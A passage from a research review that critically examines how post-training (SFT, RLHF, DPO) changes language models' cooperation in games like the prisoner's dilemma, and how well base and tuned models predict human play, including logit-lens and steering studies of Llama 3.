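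In this lineage, RLHF raised cooperation by 16 points in single decisions and by 3 points in repeated games where the model could see a short record of earlier rounds. When the record was long, RLHF lowered cooperation by 7 points.

The instruction-following stage then raised cooperation in all three conditions, including by 15 points with the long record. Later stages changed cooperation only slightly. A longer record still lowered cooperation after each of these stages, and when the average includes the trust game, the drop was larger than in the base model at every stage.

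The model cooperated more after the instruction-following stage, but its cooperation depended less on payoffs. With forty visible rounds, the fitted drop in cooperation across the payoff range was 12.6 points after RLHF and 0.8 after instruction-following. If a flat response counts against calling a base model cooperative, it should count against this checkpoint too. By the last stage, the drop was back up to 12.8 points and cooperation was still 52%, so the finished model cooperated more than the RLHF checkpoint and was about as sensitive to incentives.

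### Different recipes, small models

In repeated public goods games with forty visible rounds, DPO's effect on cooperation varied across the four model families trained with it: +6 points in OLMo 3, −1 in SmolLM2, −8 in Tülu 3 and +35 in Zephyr. RLHF raised cooperation by 7 points in InternLM2 and lowered it by 12 in Nemotron-Cascade. DeepSeekMath's mathematics training lowered cooperation by 32 points, which nearly offsets Zephyr's rise and brings the average effect of the last training step to −0.8 points. The average is +4.4 without DeepSeekMath and −1.6 without either DeepSeekMath or Zephyr. Developers used different data for both SFT and the last step, and it is not possible to tell from this comparison which differences mattered.

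Even within Zephyr, DPO raised contributions in the public goods game from 54 to 89% but lowered donations in the donation game from 27 to 15%. The two games can have almost the same incentives. With three players and a return of 0.4 to each player per unit contributed, contributing a unit costs a player 0.6 net and gives each of the others 0.4. In one of the donation settings, donating costs 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.42. The averages include other settings, so the comparison is not exact, but Zephyr was probably responding to how the prompt described the game as well as to the payoffs.

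The models in all seven families have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models can behave very differently. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in three of the four games when eighty past rounds were visible. Size alone does not keep a model cooperative, since GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell to 4% in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six of the recent models they tested, large and small, always defected in single-round dilemmas. Nemotron-Cascade, by contrast, cooperated in about 60% of single decisions at the end of its training. The *CoopShift* results are therefore better evidence of how training stages can change a model's behaviour than of how often a current frontier assistant would cooperate.

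## Base and tuned models as predictors of human play

A base model has learned to continue text that people wrote, so it may predict a person's next move better than an assistant made from it. In March 2026, three researchers tested this on 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair had a base model and a tuned model from the same developer, and both predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. The base models predicted far better in games with several rounds, but the tuned models mostly did better when people made a single decision.

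These results measure how well each kind of model predicts people's moves, not how cooperative the model is when it chooses its own. The tuned models are finished assistants, so the results also reflect post-training as a whole rather than preference tuning alone.

### From token probabilities to a score

The human decisions came from four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round of delay. In persuasion, a seller recommends a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The fourth kind was matrix games, in which a small table lists the payoffs. People played two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, for ten rounds each. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different options. In the first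 three kinds of game, people played against language models without being told so.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers wrote out each game up to the moment of decision and ended the text with the opening of a structured data record, so that the decision came next. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.54 by the sum of the two, 0.90, gives a predicted acceptance probability of 0.6. Without the structured ending, the total probability of the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, too little to compare.

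For each model and kind of game, the researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between these probabilities and what people did, counting one choice as 1 and the other as 0. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on decision words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Of the 480 possible comparisons in repeated games, 235 met both criteria. Even the best models reached a correlation of only about 0.45 in bargaining, so they predicted individual decisions loosely.

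### Repeated games, single games and lotteries

| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the four repeated settings, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons, or nearly ten for every loss. Without the filters, they won 380 of 480, or 3.8 for every loss. The filters widen the margin, but base models win most comparisons either way.

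The tuned models won 4.1 comparisons for every loss on one-shot games and 2.2 for every loss on lotteries. The one-shot set contains 2,416 games of twelve types, with about 93,000 human decisions. The lottery set contains 1,001 problems in which a person chooses between two gambles, with no other player involved.

The correlations for three of the pairs show how selective the change can be. Each cell lists the base model's correlation first and the tuned model's second.

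| Pair | Bargaining | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → −0.03 | 0.35 → −0.02 | 0.41 → −0.15 | 0.19 → 0.67 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.34 → −0.10 | 0.17 → −0.19 | 0.39 → −0.08 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 → −0.10 | 0.26 → −0.03 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.75 → 0.67 |

Tuning eliminated Llama's ability to predict bargaining but greatly improved its predictions of lottery choices, so it cannot have made the model worse at prediction in general. It made Qwen 2.5 worse at both. The base model also had the higher correlation on lotteries in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, so the tuned models' overall lead on lotteries comes from other model families.

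The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the repeated matrix games, it rose from 0.04 to 0.11, so small models do not explain the result. The very small p-values for the win counts are less reliable, because their calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. More than a quarter of the pairs are Qwen models, and some pairs share a base or tuned model.

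The evidence for the one-shot result is weaker. The appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and all of them lie between −0.13 and 0.16. Base and tuned models have the higher correlation about equally often, and no pair would pass the 0.3 filter. The researchers may have scored the predictions differently for the headline count, but the listed correlations do not support a four-to-one lead.

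### What changes after the first round

In the first round of the repeated games, before there was any history, tuned models beat base models at predicting human play by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining lead is too large to attribute to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

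Part of this reversal could occur because bargaining ends when someone accepts, so the later rounds include only players who did not settle early. But the prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds for everyone, and the same reversal occurred there. Tuned models led 20 to 12 in rounds 1 to 3, and base models led 93 to 23 in rounds 4 to 7. The later lead is clear, but the early one is uncertain because few pairs passed the filters in those rounds.

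The researchers take this to mean that base models capture reciprocity, retaliation and other reactions to earlier moves. But by round 4 the record contains several of the person's own moves, and someone who has defected three times will often defect again. A base model could predict that by continuing the pattern, without representing any reason for it. One could test this by comparing the base models with a simple rule such as "this person will repeat the last move", or by looking only at the rounds in which people changed their move.

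### The same text for both models

Tuned models are trained on text in a chat template, which marks the system's instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns, while base models are trained mostly on plain text. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format, so the template could have caused some of the difference.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the same format for both models. Base models won 83% of comparisons (5.0 wins per loss) when both received plain text and 84% (5.3 wins per loss) when both received the chat template, compared with 91% in the main test. The margin was almost the same in both formats, even though plain text disadvantages the tuned model and the template disadvantages the base model. The difference in format accounts for some of the original margin, but base models keep a large lead when the format is the same.

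They also tried fourteen wordings of the prompt. Four wordings produced too few usable answers, mostly because they dropped the structured ending. In the other ten, they asked the model, for example, to act as an outside observer, to value fairness, to maximise personal gain or to go by gut feeling. The base models kept their advantage under these changes.

A further objection is that next-token probabilities may understate how well tuned models can predict people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on how well they predict the distribution of a group's answers to surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. It used token probabilities for the base models but had the tuned models state percentages in words, because tuned models did much better that way. With this method, tuned models above about 10 billion parameters predicted better than their base versions.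 Qwen 2.5 72B scored 13 out of 100 as a base model and 28 after tuning, where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common.

*SimBench* contains only self-contained questions with no interaction, so it does not contradict the result for repeated games. It does suggest that asking models to state percentages, instead of reading their token probabilities, might narrow the gap between base and tuned models in those games. But the method of obtaining predictions cannot easily explain why tuned models predict human choices worse than base models in later rounds and better on lotteries, since the researchers used token probabilities for both.

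### Two meanings of "normative"

The researchers argue that tuning explains their results because it makes models normative rather than descriptive. People who judge answers reward what they approve of, such as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate conduct. Tuning makes highly rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely, including things that people do but seldom endorse, such as bluffing and retaliation. The tuned model therefore predicts people well only when they behave as they think they should.

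As evidence, the researchers compared the models' predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium probabilities, compared with an average of 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. The tuned model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs of base and tuned models.

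This evidence fits the explanation only if "normative" means the textbook strategy for a self-interested player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, and people who judge answers for kindness or fairness would be unlikely to prefer that. A model that moves towards equilibrium in this game moves away from cooperation. But the average covers all twelve types of game, and cooperation is the equilibrium in some of them, so it doesn't show whether predictions for the prisoner's dilemma moved towards cooperation or defection.

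Even as a textbook standard, the measure is odd for a third of the games. These games have more than one equilibrium in which each player takes a definite action, but the researchers used the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. For example, a joint project might pay 4 to each player if both join and nothing to someone who joins alone, while staying out always pays 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each player joins 25% of the time, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the project's value doubles to 8, that falls to 12.5%, even though a better project is not a sensible reason to join less often.

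The same ambiguity appears in the wider literature. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of strategic games, describes language models as fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, and presents this pattern as strikingly consistent. These descriptions agree for some games, but in a dilemma, being more cooperative than people and being closer to equilibrium are opposite errors.

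The prediction results are therefore compatible with tuning that teaches textbook answers, agreeable answers, or a mixture that depends on the game. As the researchers point out, one-shot matrix games appear in many textbooks and exam questions, so a model trained on worked solutions could learn the equilibrium without preference judgements.

### Do tuned models expect too much cooperation?

If tuning made models overestimate people's goodwill, tuned models should predict more cooperation and acceptance than actually occurs. The correlations cannot test this because they ignore the average level of the predictions. Suppose a person accepts two offers out of four. A model that assigns acceptance probabilities of 0.9 to the accepted offers and 0.7 to the refused ones gets a perfect correlation of 1, although its predictions average 80% instead of 50%. A model that assigns 0.3 and 0.1 also gets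 a correlation of 1, although its predictions average only 20%. The appendix lists correlations for every pair but no average predicted rates.

The correlations show that tuning changed which offers the model treated as acceptable, and did not just make it more agreeable in general. In bargaining, the correlation between Llama 3 70B's predictions and human decisions fell from 0.35 before tuning to −0.36 after it, which means that the tuned model tended to give higher acceptance probabilities to the offers that people tended to refuse. Raising every prediction by the same amount would not have changed the order of the offers, or the correlation.

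An older experiment provides direct evidence on levels. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, asked three chatbots to predict how people divide money in the dictator game, using 108 experiments from 12 countries. Only GPT-4 reproduced the main types of behaviour, which were keeping everything, splitting evenly and giving everything away. It consistently overestimated how many people are altruistic and underestimated how many are selfish. This error fits the suspicion about tuning, but without results from GPT-4's base model, we can't tell whether tuning caused it.

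### Psych-201

In May 2026 a much larger collaboration reported that post-training makes models worse at predicting human behavior in general. Its dataset, Psych-201, covers 208,021 participants in psychology experiments on learning, memory, risk, language and other subjects. Each prompt contains one participant's whole session, trial by trial, with markers around the person's responses. The team tested models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on participants it had set aside.

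The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, and overconfidence raises the score. If people choose option A 70% of the time, a model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61 on average. A model that always gives A 0.95 scores 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 0.5.

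Post-training consistently made the fit slightly worse. The team calculated the difference between base and tuned models in standard deviations (Cohen's d) for each experiment, then averaged the results. Instruction tuning worsened the fit by 0.11 and reasoning training by 0.14. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A preference for agreeable answers is unlikely to have caused the larger effect, since reasoning training rewards correct final answers rather than approval.

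Among Qwen models, the gap between base and tuned models widened from one generation to the next. The newer base models fit human behaviour better than the older ones, but the tuned models did not improve as much.

Overconfidence is an obvious possible explanation, because tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one answer. Hu and colleagues found in *SimBench* that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinions differ. They attribute this to a benefit from following instructions and an opposing loss from narrowing the range of answers. The overconfidence explanation needs no assumption about approval or norms, because a model that always puts most of its probability on one answer will do well whenever people are nearly unanimous, whatever they agree on.

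Overconfidence cannot fully explain why tuned models predict people's choices less well. The Psych-201 study also measured accuracy, the share of choices in which the person took the option the model rated most probable. Overconfidence does not affect accuracy, because turning a prediction of 0.7 into 0.95 leaves the same option first. Tuned models were still less accurate than their base versions for every training objective, family and size tested. The correlations in the March comparison also stay the same if all of a model's predictions are stretched away from their average. Tuned models must therefore also be getting the order of people's options wrong.

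The chat template does not help the tuned models here either. Adding it made their predictions worse, so the main results use plain text, which gave the best fit even for models that have a template. Describing the participant to the model, a common way of trying to make simulated people more realistic, also did not help.

Psych-201 is weaker evidence about games than its size suggests. Only seven of the roughly 110 newly collected experiments are economic games, and two of these also supplied human data for the March comparison. An average over all the experiments is weak evidence of whether tuning distorts expectations of cooperation.

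An earlier paper by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, claimed the opposite. It compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF on subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. Competent speakers mostly agree on these matters, so a model can become more human-like on them just by becoming more reliable. The comparison also covers only one model family, whereas Psych-201 shows the loss in three.

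### Predicting a move and making one

A model that predicts human play well doesn't necessarily play like a human, and the reverse is also true. It could correctly expect people to retaliate after a defection and still cooperate on its own turn. It could also match people's average cooperation rate as a player without being able to predict which of them will defect. Liu and colleagues also treat predicting human choices as a separate target from their measures of cooperation.

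Unless the prompt asks for a prediction, a tuned model may treat the game as addressed to itself and give the move it would make, rather than the one it expects a person to make. One of the alternative wordings in the March comparison told the model to predict what a participant had decided, and the base models still predicted better, so this confusion is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses base models to simulate groups of people in cooperation games, partly on the basis that base models are not agents in the way that instruction-tuned models are. On this view, a base model's cooperation rate is a prediction of how the kind of player the prompt seems to describe would act. If the rate changes after tuning, that may reflect a change in the character the model plays as much as a change in its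 preferences.

It is unsettled whether models that predict human players well also play like them. An online reply to the Psych-201 results, *should we train llms to be human*, raises the question of whether models that behave unlike people also understand people less well. Answering it would require testing the same tuned models twice, once as predictors of human players and once as players themselves.

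When tuned models do play, they often cooperate more than people. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated significantly more often than 112 human participants in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, and people responded more to the payoffs than GPT-4o did. Gao and Raffo tested five small models, including Qwen, and several cooperated more than 80% of the time with changing partners, far more often than people did. Neither experiment included a base model, so these tuned models may still cooperate less than their base models, as many tuned models in *CoopShift* did in repeated play.

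The human baseline in such comparisons also varies. Liu and colleagues cite public goods experiments that varied how much each contribution returns to the group, some over ten rounds and others in a single decision. One of the single-decision studies detected no response to the return. In a one-shot game, a base model whose contributions hardly change with the payoffs may be ignoring the game, but that alone does not distinguish it from a group of people.

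## Where the cooperative answer arises inside Llama 3

Comparing the moves of base and tuned models can show that tuning changed the outcome, but not where in the model's computation the change occurs. In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the internal computation of base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B during a prisoner's dilemma. They found a strong pull towards "Cooperate" in the base model, while in the tuned model this pull dropped late in the computation. This reversed their guess in an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, that the pull was "likely instilled by reinforcement learning from human feedback".

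### Play in the named game

The behavioural experiments used four tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt named the game, described the model as a rational agent whose goal was to maximise its own total payoff, and stated that the Nash equilibrium was for both players to defect.

Despite this prompt, the three larger models cooperated in every round of all ten runs when they had to answer with a single word. Llama-3-8B cooperated in only about 2% of rounds.

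Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report the results as a distance from the Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate in a share p of rounds, each player's probabilities of cooperating and defecting both differ from equilibrium by p, so the distance is √(4p²), or 2p. It ranges from 0 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation. If the two players cooperate at different rates, their average rate is at most half the distance.

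| Model | One-word answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Optional private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

When told to think step by step, Llama-3-70B switched from always cooperating to always defecting. The two Qwen models cooperated in at most 22% and 15% of rounds on average, though runs of the 32B model varied widely. When the prompt merely allowed private reasoning, the larger models cooperated more than they did under the step-by-step instruction.

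Even when they answered in one word, the larger models' cooperation depended on their partner. They cooperated with one another in every round, but soon defected when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defected early. The distances in these mixed games averaged 0.07 to 0.09, so the larger partner cooperated in at most about three rounds out of fifty. Self-play could not have revealed this dependence on the partner. The larger models look more like the copying player described earlier than like one that lets others exploit it.

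### The logit lens

Llama-3-8B processes text in 32 layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that final conversion after an earlier layer to show the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

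Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the scores for the two action words. If z(C) is the score for "Cooperate" and z(D) the score for "Defect", the provisional probability of cooperating is

σ(z(C) − z(D)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. They used constructed game records instead of real ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma prompts the opponent had defected for fifty rounds.

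The tuned 8B model favoured "Defect" through roughly the first three quarters of its layers. The probability of cooperating then climbed to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the output. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the climb a cooperative override and the fall a correction. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the probability reached 0.97 at layer 77 and ended at 0.82. Qwen2.5-72B favoured "Defect" through its middle layers, then also reached 0.97 at layer 77 and ended at 0.59.

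In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating passed 0.60 by layer 13. It peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and later layers did not correct it.

The override was stronger in the base model than in the tuned model, and only the tuned model showed the late fall. If tuning had created the override, the base model should have shown a weaker one or none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore conclude that tuning restrains a cooperative tendency that pretraining created. They suggest that this tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this.

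*CoopShift* found a change in the same direction in a close relative, the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which also cooperated much less in the public goods game after supervised fine-tuning.

### Steering the decision

The lens only lets researchers observe internal states, but they can test whether a state affects the answer by changing it while the model runs. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector to the residual stream and see how the output changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos obtained a vector from differences between average internal states at layer 22, then added multiples of it at layers 20, 22 and 24 of the tuned 8B model.

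Without steering, the model gave "Defect" a probability of 0.61. Subtracting five times the vector raised this to 0.995. Adding fifteen times the vector raised the probability of "Cooperate" to 0.97. But the model's writing was already visibly worse at ten times the vector, and at twenty times in either direction it broke down into repetition.

A more delicate test, clamping, changes only one component of the residual stream at one position. If h is the residual stream and v is the vector scaled to length 1, then h·v measures how far h points along v. Clamping replaces h with

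h + (c − h·v)v,

which sets that component to a chosen value c and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. As c rose from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model still wrote fluent text.

This is good evidence that changing the internal state can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the researchers found the model's own cooperation mechanism. When they repeated the extraction on three new prompt samples, they got three vectors that were nearly identical to each other but almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping along these new vectors never raised the probability of cooperating above 0.51.

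Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried three random directions. Clamping one of them at the same extreme values moved the probability between 0.11 and 0.79, and clamping another moved it between 0.04 and 0.86. They dismiss these effects as erratic, partly because they run the opposite way, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The original vector's range is wider, but not by enough to show that the vector is special.

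The vector's effect in the stag hunt also makes it hard to call cooperative. In that game, both players earn most if both hunt the stag, while hunting a hare is the safe choice. Although the vector favours "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma, adding it in the stag hunt pushed the model towards the hare.

Whatever the vector represents, these interventions cannot show which stage of training produced it, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered only the tuned model.

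### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

The prisoner's dilemma is a textbook example, and the names of its actions have moral connotations. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in stages to test whether the models were responding to the incentives or to the wording. They removed the statement of the equilibrium, then the name of the game. Next, they replaced each payoff x with 2x + 1, which turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 11, 7, 3 and 1 but leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Finally, they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate when the models answered in one word.

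| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated until the last change, which gave the actions neutral labels. They then chose a mixture of both actions. The order of the options alone cannot explain the difference. "Cooperate" came first in the original prompt, but the larger models did not keep choosing that action once it was called "Circle".

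The lens readings for the 8B model also changed with the labels. The late climb in the probability of the cooperative action appeared in all four versions that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", with peaks between 0.93 and 0.95. It did not appear with neutral labels, where the probability peaked at layer 8 and then declined to 0.15.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then tested the models on 48 randomly generated games with two players, two actions each and neutral labels. Six of the games were social dilemmas. The three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time in these, but Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one. The paper's conclusion that no model locked into cooperation on any of the six therefore holds for the larger models but not for Llama-3-8B.

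The random games test the effect of the labels less directly than the disguised prisoner's dilemma does, because their payoffs also differ from the textbook ones and are usually unequal between the players. In the dilemma where Llama-3-8B cooperated, the players earn 6 and 7 if both cooperate and 5 and 6 if both defect, so each gains only 1 point from mutual cooperation.

A small experiment in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) separates the word "cooperate" from the cooperative action. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose a first move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs per condition. One version swapped the payoffs, so that "cooperate" became the selfish choice and mutual "defection" gave the better joint result. When the prompt named the game, both models still chose "cooperate" in every run of this version. Measuring cooperation by that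 word would therefore have counted every selfish choice as cooperative.

However, Ong's results also show that models can cooperate without the word. When the actions were called X and Y, the models chose the one that the payoffs made cooperative in 70 to 100% of runs, whichever letter it had. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues likewise labelled the actions in their prisoner's dilemma "Option A" and "Option B". Five of their seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time whenever they could see at least one earlier round, even though they reasoned before choosing. Liu and colleagues had asked the models to seek long-term rewards and told them there was a 99% chance of another round. How much the action names matter may therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

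Some researchers now design their experiments to account for this risk. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment that draws neutral letter pairs at random and shuffles the order of the two options in every round. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the scale of the payoffs also changed cooperation, by amounts that depended on the model and the language.

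### Does tuning restrain cooperation?

The base-model result comes from one pair of models, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not repeat it after they improved their method. Both curves in that comparison come from an earlier set of randomly generated records that they had not fixed in advance. The tuned model peaked at about 0.80 on those records and at 0.95 on the new, fixed ones, so changing the prompts alone moved the peak by about 15 points. The base model's peak of about 0.99 came from the earlier records, so it should be compared with the tuned model's 0.80. The missing correction in the base model is a larger difference and may well appear again in a repeat, but nobody has yet tested the base model on the new prompts.

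The internal tests also left out the chat template that the tuned models had used when they played. Without it, the tuned 8B model continued the prompt with "Please respond with your answer", so the lens compared two action words when the model was about to write neither. The March study of human play filtered out such cases.

A more basic problem is that the lens readings don't match how the models play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the final readings of 0.39, 0.82 and 0.59 put the three models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. This holds only if Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 means full cooperation, as they describe it. On their own scale it means constant defection, so Llama-3-70B never cooperated despite having the most cooperative reading.

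The readings fit the one-word answers better, since only the 8B model ended below one half. But the lens prompts showed an opponent who had defected fifty times, and in actual games Llama-3-70B stopped cooperating with a partner who defected.

In Llama-3-8B too, the reading did not match how the model played. The final reading stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 in all four versions of the game that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%. The late correction was equally present whether the model cooperated or defected, so it cannot determine which the model does. Finding it only in the tuned model therefore does not establish that tuning made the model defect.

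The choice of model also limits what the comparison can show about why tuned assistants cooperate so readily, because the tuned 8B model mostly defected in the named game. The three models that did cooperate have no base-model readings, so tuning might have weakened cooperation in the small model and strengthened it in the large ones. Even for the 8B pair, the comparison covers all of post-training and cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

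A base model may also prefer "Cooperate" for reasons unrelated to playing the game, such as the word being listed first. The same doubt applies to the Llama 3.1 base model in *CoopShift*. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not have their base model play, so its reading of nearly 1 cannot be compared with actual choices. They also did not repeat the label test on it.

Little evidence supports the further claim that the models work out the equilibrium and then suppress it. A simple classifier could recover the opponent's past moves from the first layer of Llama-3-8B with 96% accuracy, but it could identify the equilibrium action at most 56% of the time at any layer. In the 48 random games, where nothing triggered the cooperative words, Llama-3-70B never came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, while Qwen2.5-72B did in 42% of them. An early lean towards "Defect" in a famous game may just be a learned association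 with that game.

One small model had a preference for the word "Cooperate" before any tuning. Such a preference therefore does not have to come from human feedback, but this finding does not establish how feedback affects it.

### M-CARE and the missing controls

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, raised a similar doubt about human feedback, based only on models' behaviour. *M-CARE* proposes a format for reporting odd behaviour in AI models, modelled on medical case reports. One of its twenty cases concerns cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each round had an 85% chance of being followed by another.

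Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with each other in about 95% of rounds when they had no special instructions, and two copies of Claude Sonnet did so in every round. Telling one Haiku player to win aggressively and the other never to lose cut the cooperation rate to about 20%. Jeong had first linked the cooperative default to RLHF, then tested three small models that ran locally:

| Model | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
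|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| EXAONE 3.5 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 35.8% | 11.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71% of the time overall. If two players each cooperated independently at that rate, both would cooperate in about 51% of rounds, and exactly one would defect in 41%. The observed figures are close to these, so they show little sign that the copies were rewarding or punishing each other. The sample is small, since each model played ten matches and a match under these rules lasts fewer than seven rounds on average.

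Jeong infers that cooperation is widespread but not universal, and the results support this. Jeong also infers that cooperation does not simply rise with model size or with the intensity of RLHF. This is harder to support, because the three small models differ in their pretraining data and in every later stage of training, and Jeong did not measure how intensively their developers had used RLHF or test any of their base versions. *M-CARE* lists a comparison of base and tuned versions of the same model as a planned experiment. That comparison would supply the record of play that the lens study lacks.

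## How rewording the instructions changes cooperation

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the effect of training only if both models receive the same prompt. Researchers often change the prompt too, giving the base model plain text and the tuned model chat-formatted instructions. Experiments on tuned models suggest that new instructions can change cooperation as much as any stage of training described so far.

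### Two sets of instructions for GPT-4o

The clearest case comes from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which had GPT-4o play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each time, GPT-4o reported what it would do as first mover, as second mover if the other player cooperated, and as second mover if the other player defected. The researchers used six sets of payoffs and ran each one 50 times in separate conversations.

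The study used two system prompts (instructions that come before the question). The original was the text that human participants had read in an earlier laboratory experiment, and the refined prompt was a shorter version adapted for language models. The table gives average cooperation rates over the six payoff sets, with the results for those human participants in the last column.

| Decision | GPT-4o, original prompt | GPT-4o, refined prompt | People |
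|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 95% | 97% | 30% |
| After the other player cooperated | 95% | 98% | 31% |
| After the other player defected | 95% | 2% | 6% |

Only GPT-4o's response to defection changed. It ranged from 86 to 100% across the payoff sets with the original prompt and from 0 to 8% with the refined one. The researchers describe the model's behaviour under the two prompts as qualitatively similar, which is true of the other two decisions and of the trust and ultimatum games they also ran, but not of the response to defection.

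GPT-4o looks like an unconditional cooperator with the original prompt and a conditional cooperator with the refined one. In one payoff set, mutual cooperation gives each player 75, mutual defection gives each 30, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. With the original prompt, a selfish partner who moves first would exploit GPT-4o by defecting, which would earn 90 compared with about 71 for cooperating. With the refined prompt, the same partner would cooperate, since that would earn 75 compared with 30 for defecting.

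Rewording the instructions can change how often a model cooperates because its weights determine the probability of each possible answer given the prompt, not one cooperation rate for all prompts. Each experiment tests a few prompts, so a label like "unconditional cooperator" describes how the model responds to a particular prompt.

### What the refinement changed

The original instructions are long and written for participants in a lab. They include requests not to communicate and to raise a hand with questions, and they explain the random pairing, the payment in euros and the rules of two kinds of game. The refined prompt omits nearly all of this, values each point at $0.50, and adds that decisions should be based on "what you think will maximize your points".

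The added sentence telling the model to maximise points does not explain the results well. A second mover who wanted only points would defect even after the first mover cooperated, since nobody can retaliate, but GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in that position. The researchers also tested a version of the short prompt that left out the sentence and asked the model to consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant acted in the same way. Cooperation after defection was 0% with this version, so the low rate does not depend on an instruction to maximise points, although the moral wording may have had its own effect. The length of the original text and its laboratory setting remain possible causes, but the researchers changed everything together, so the experiment cannot identify which part mattered.

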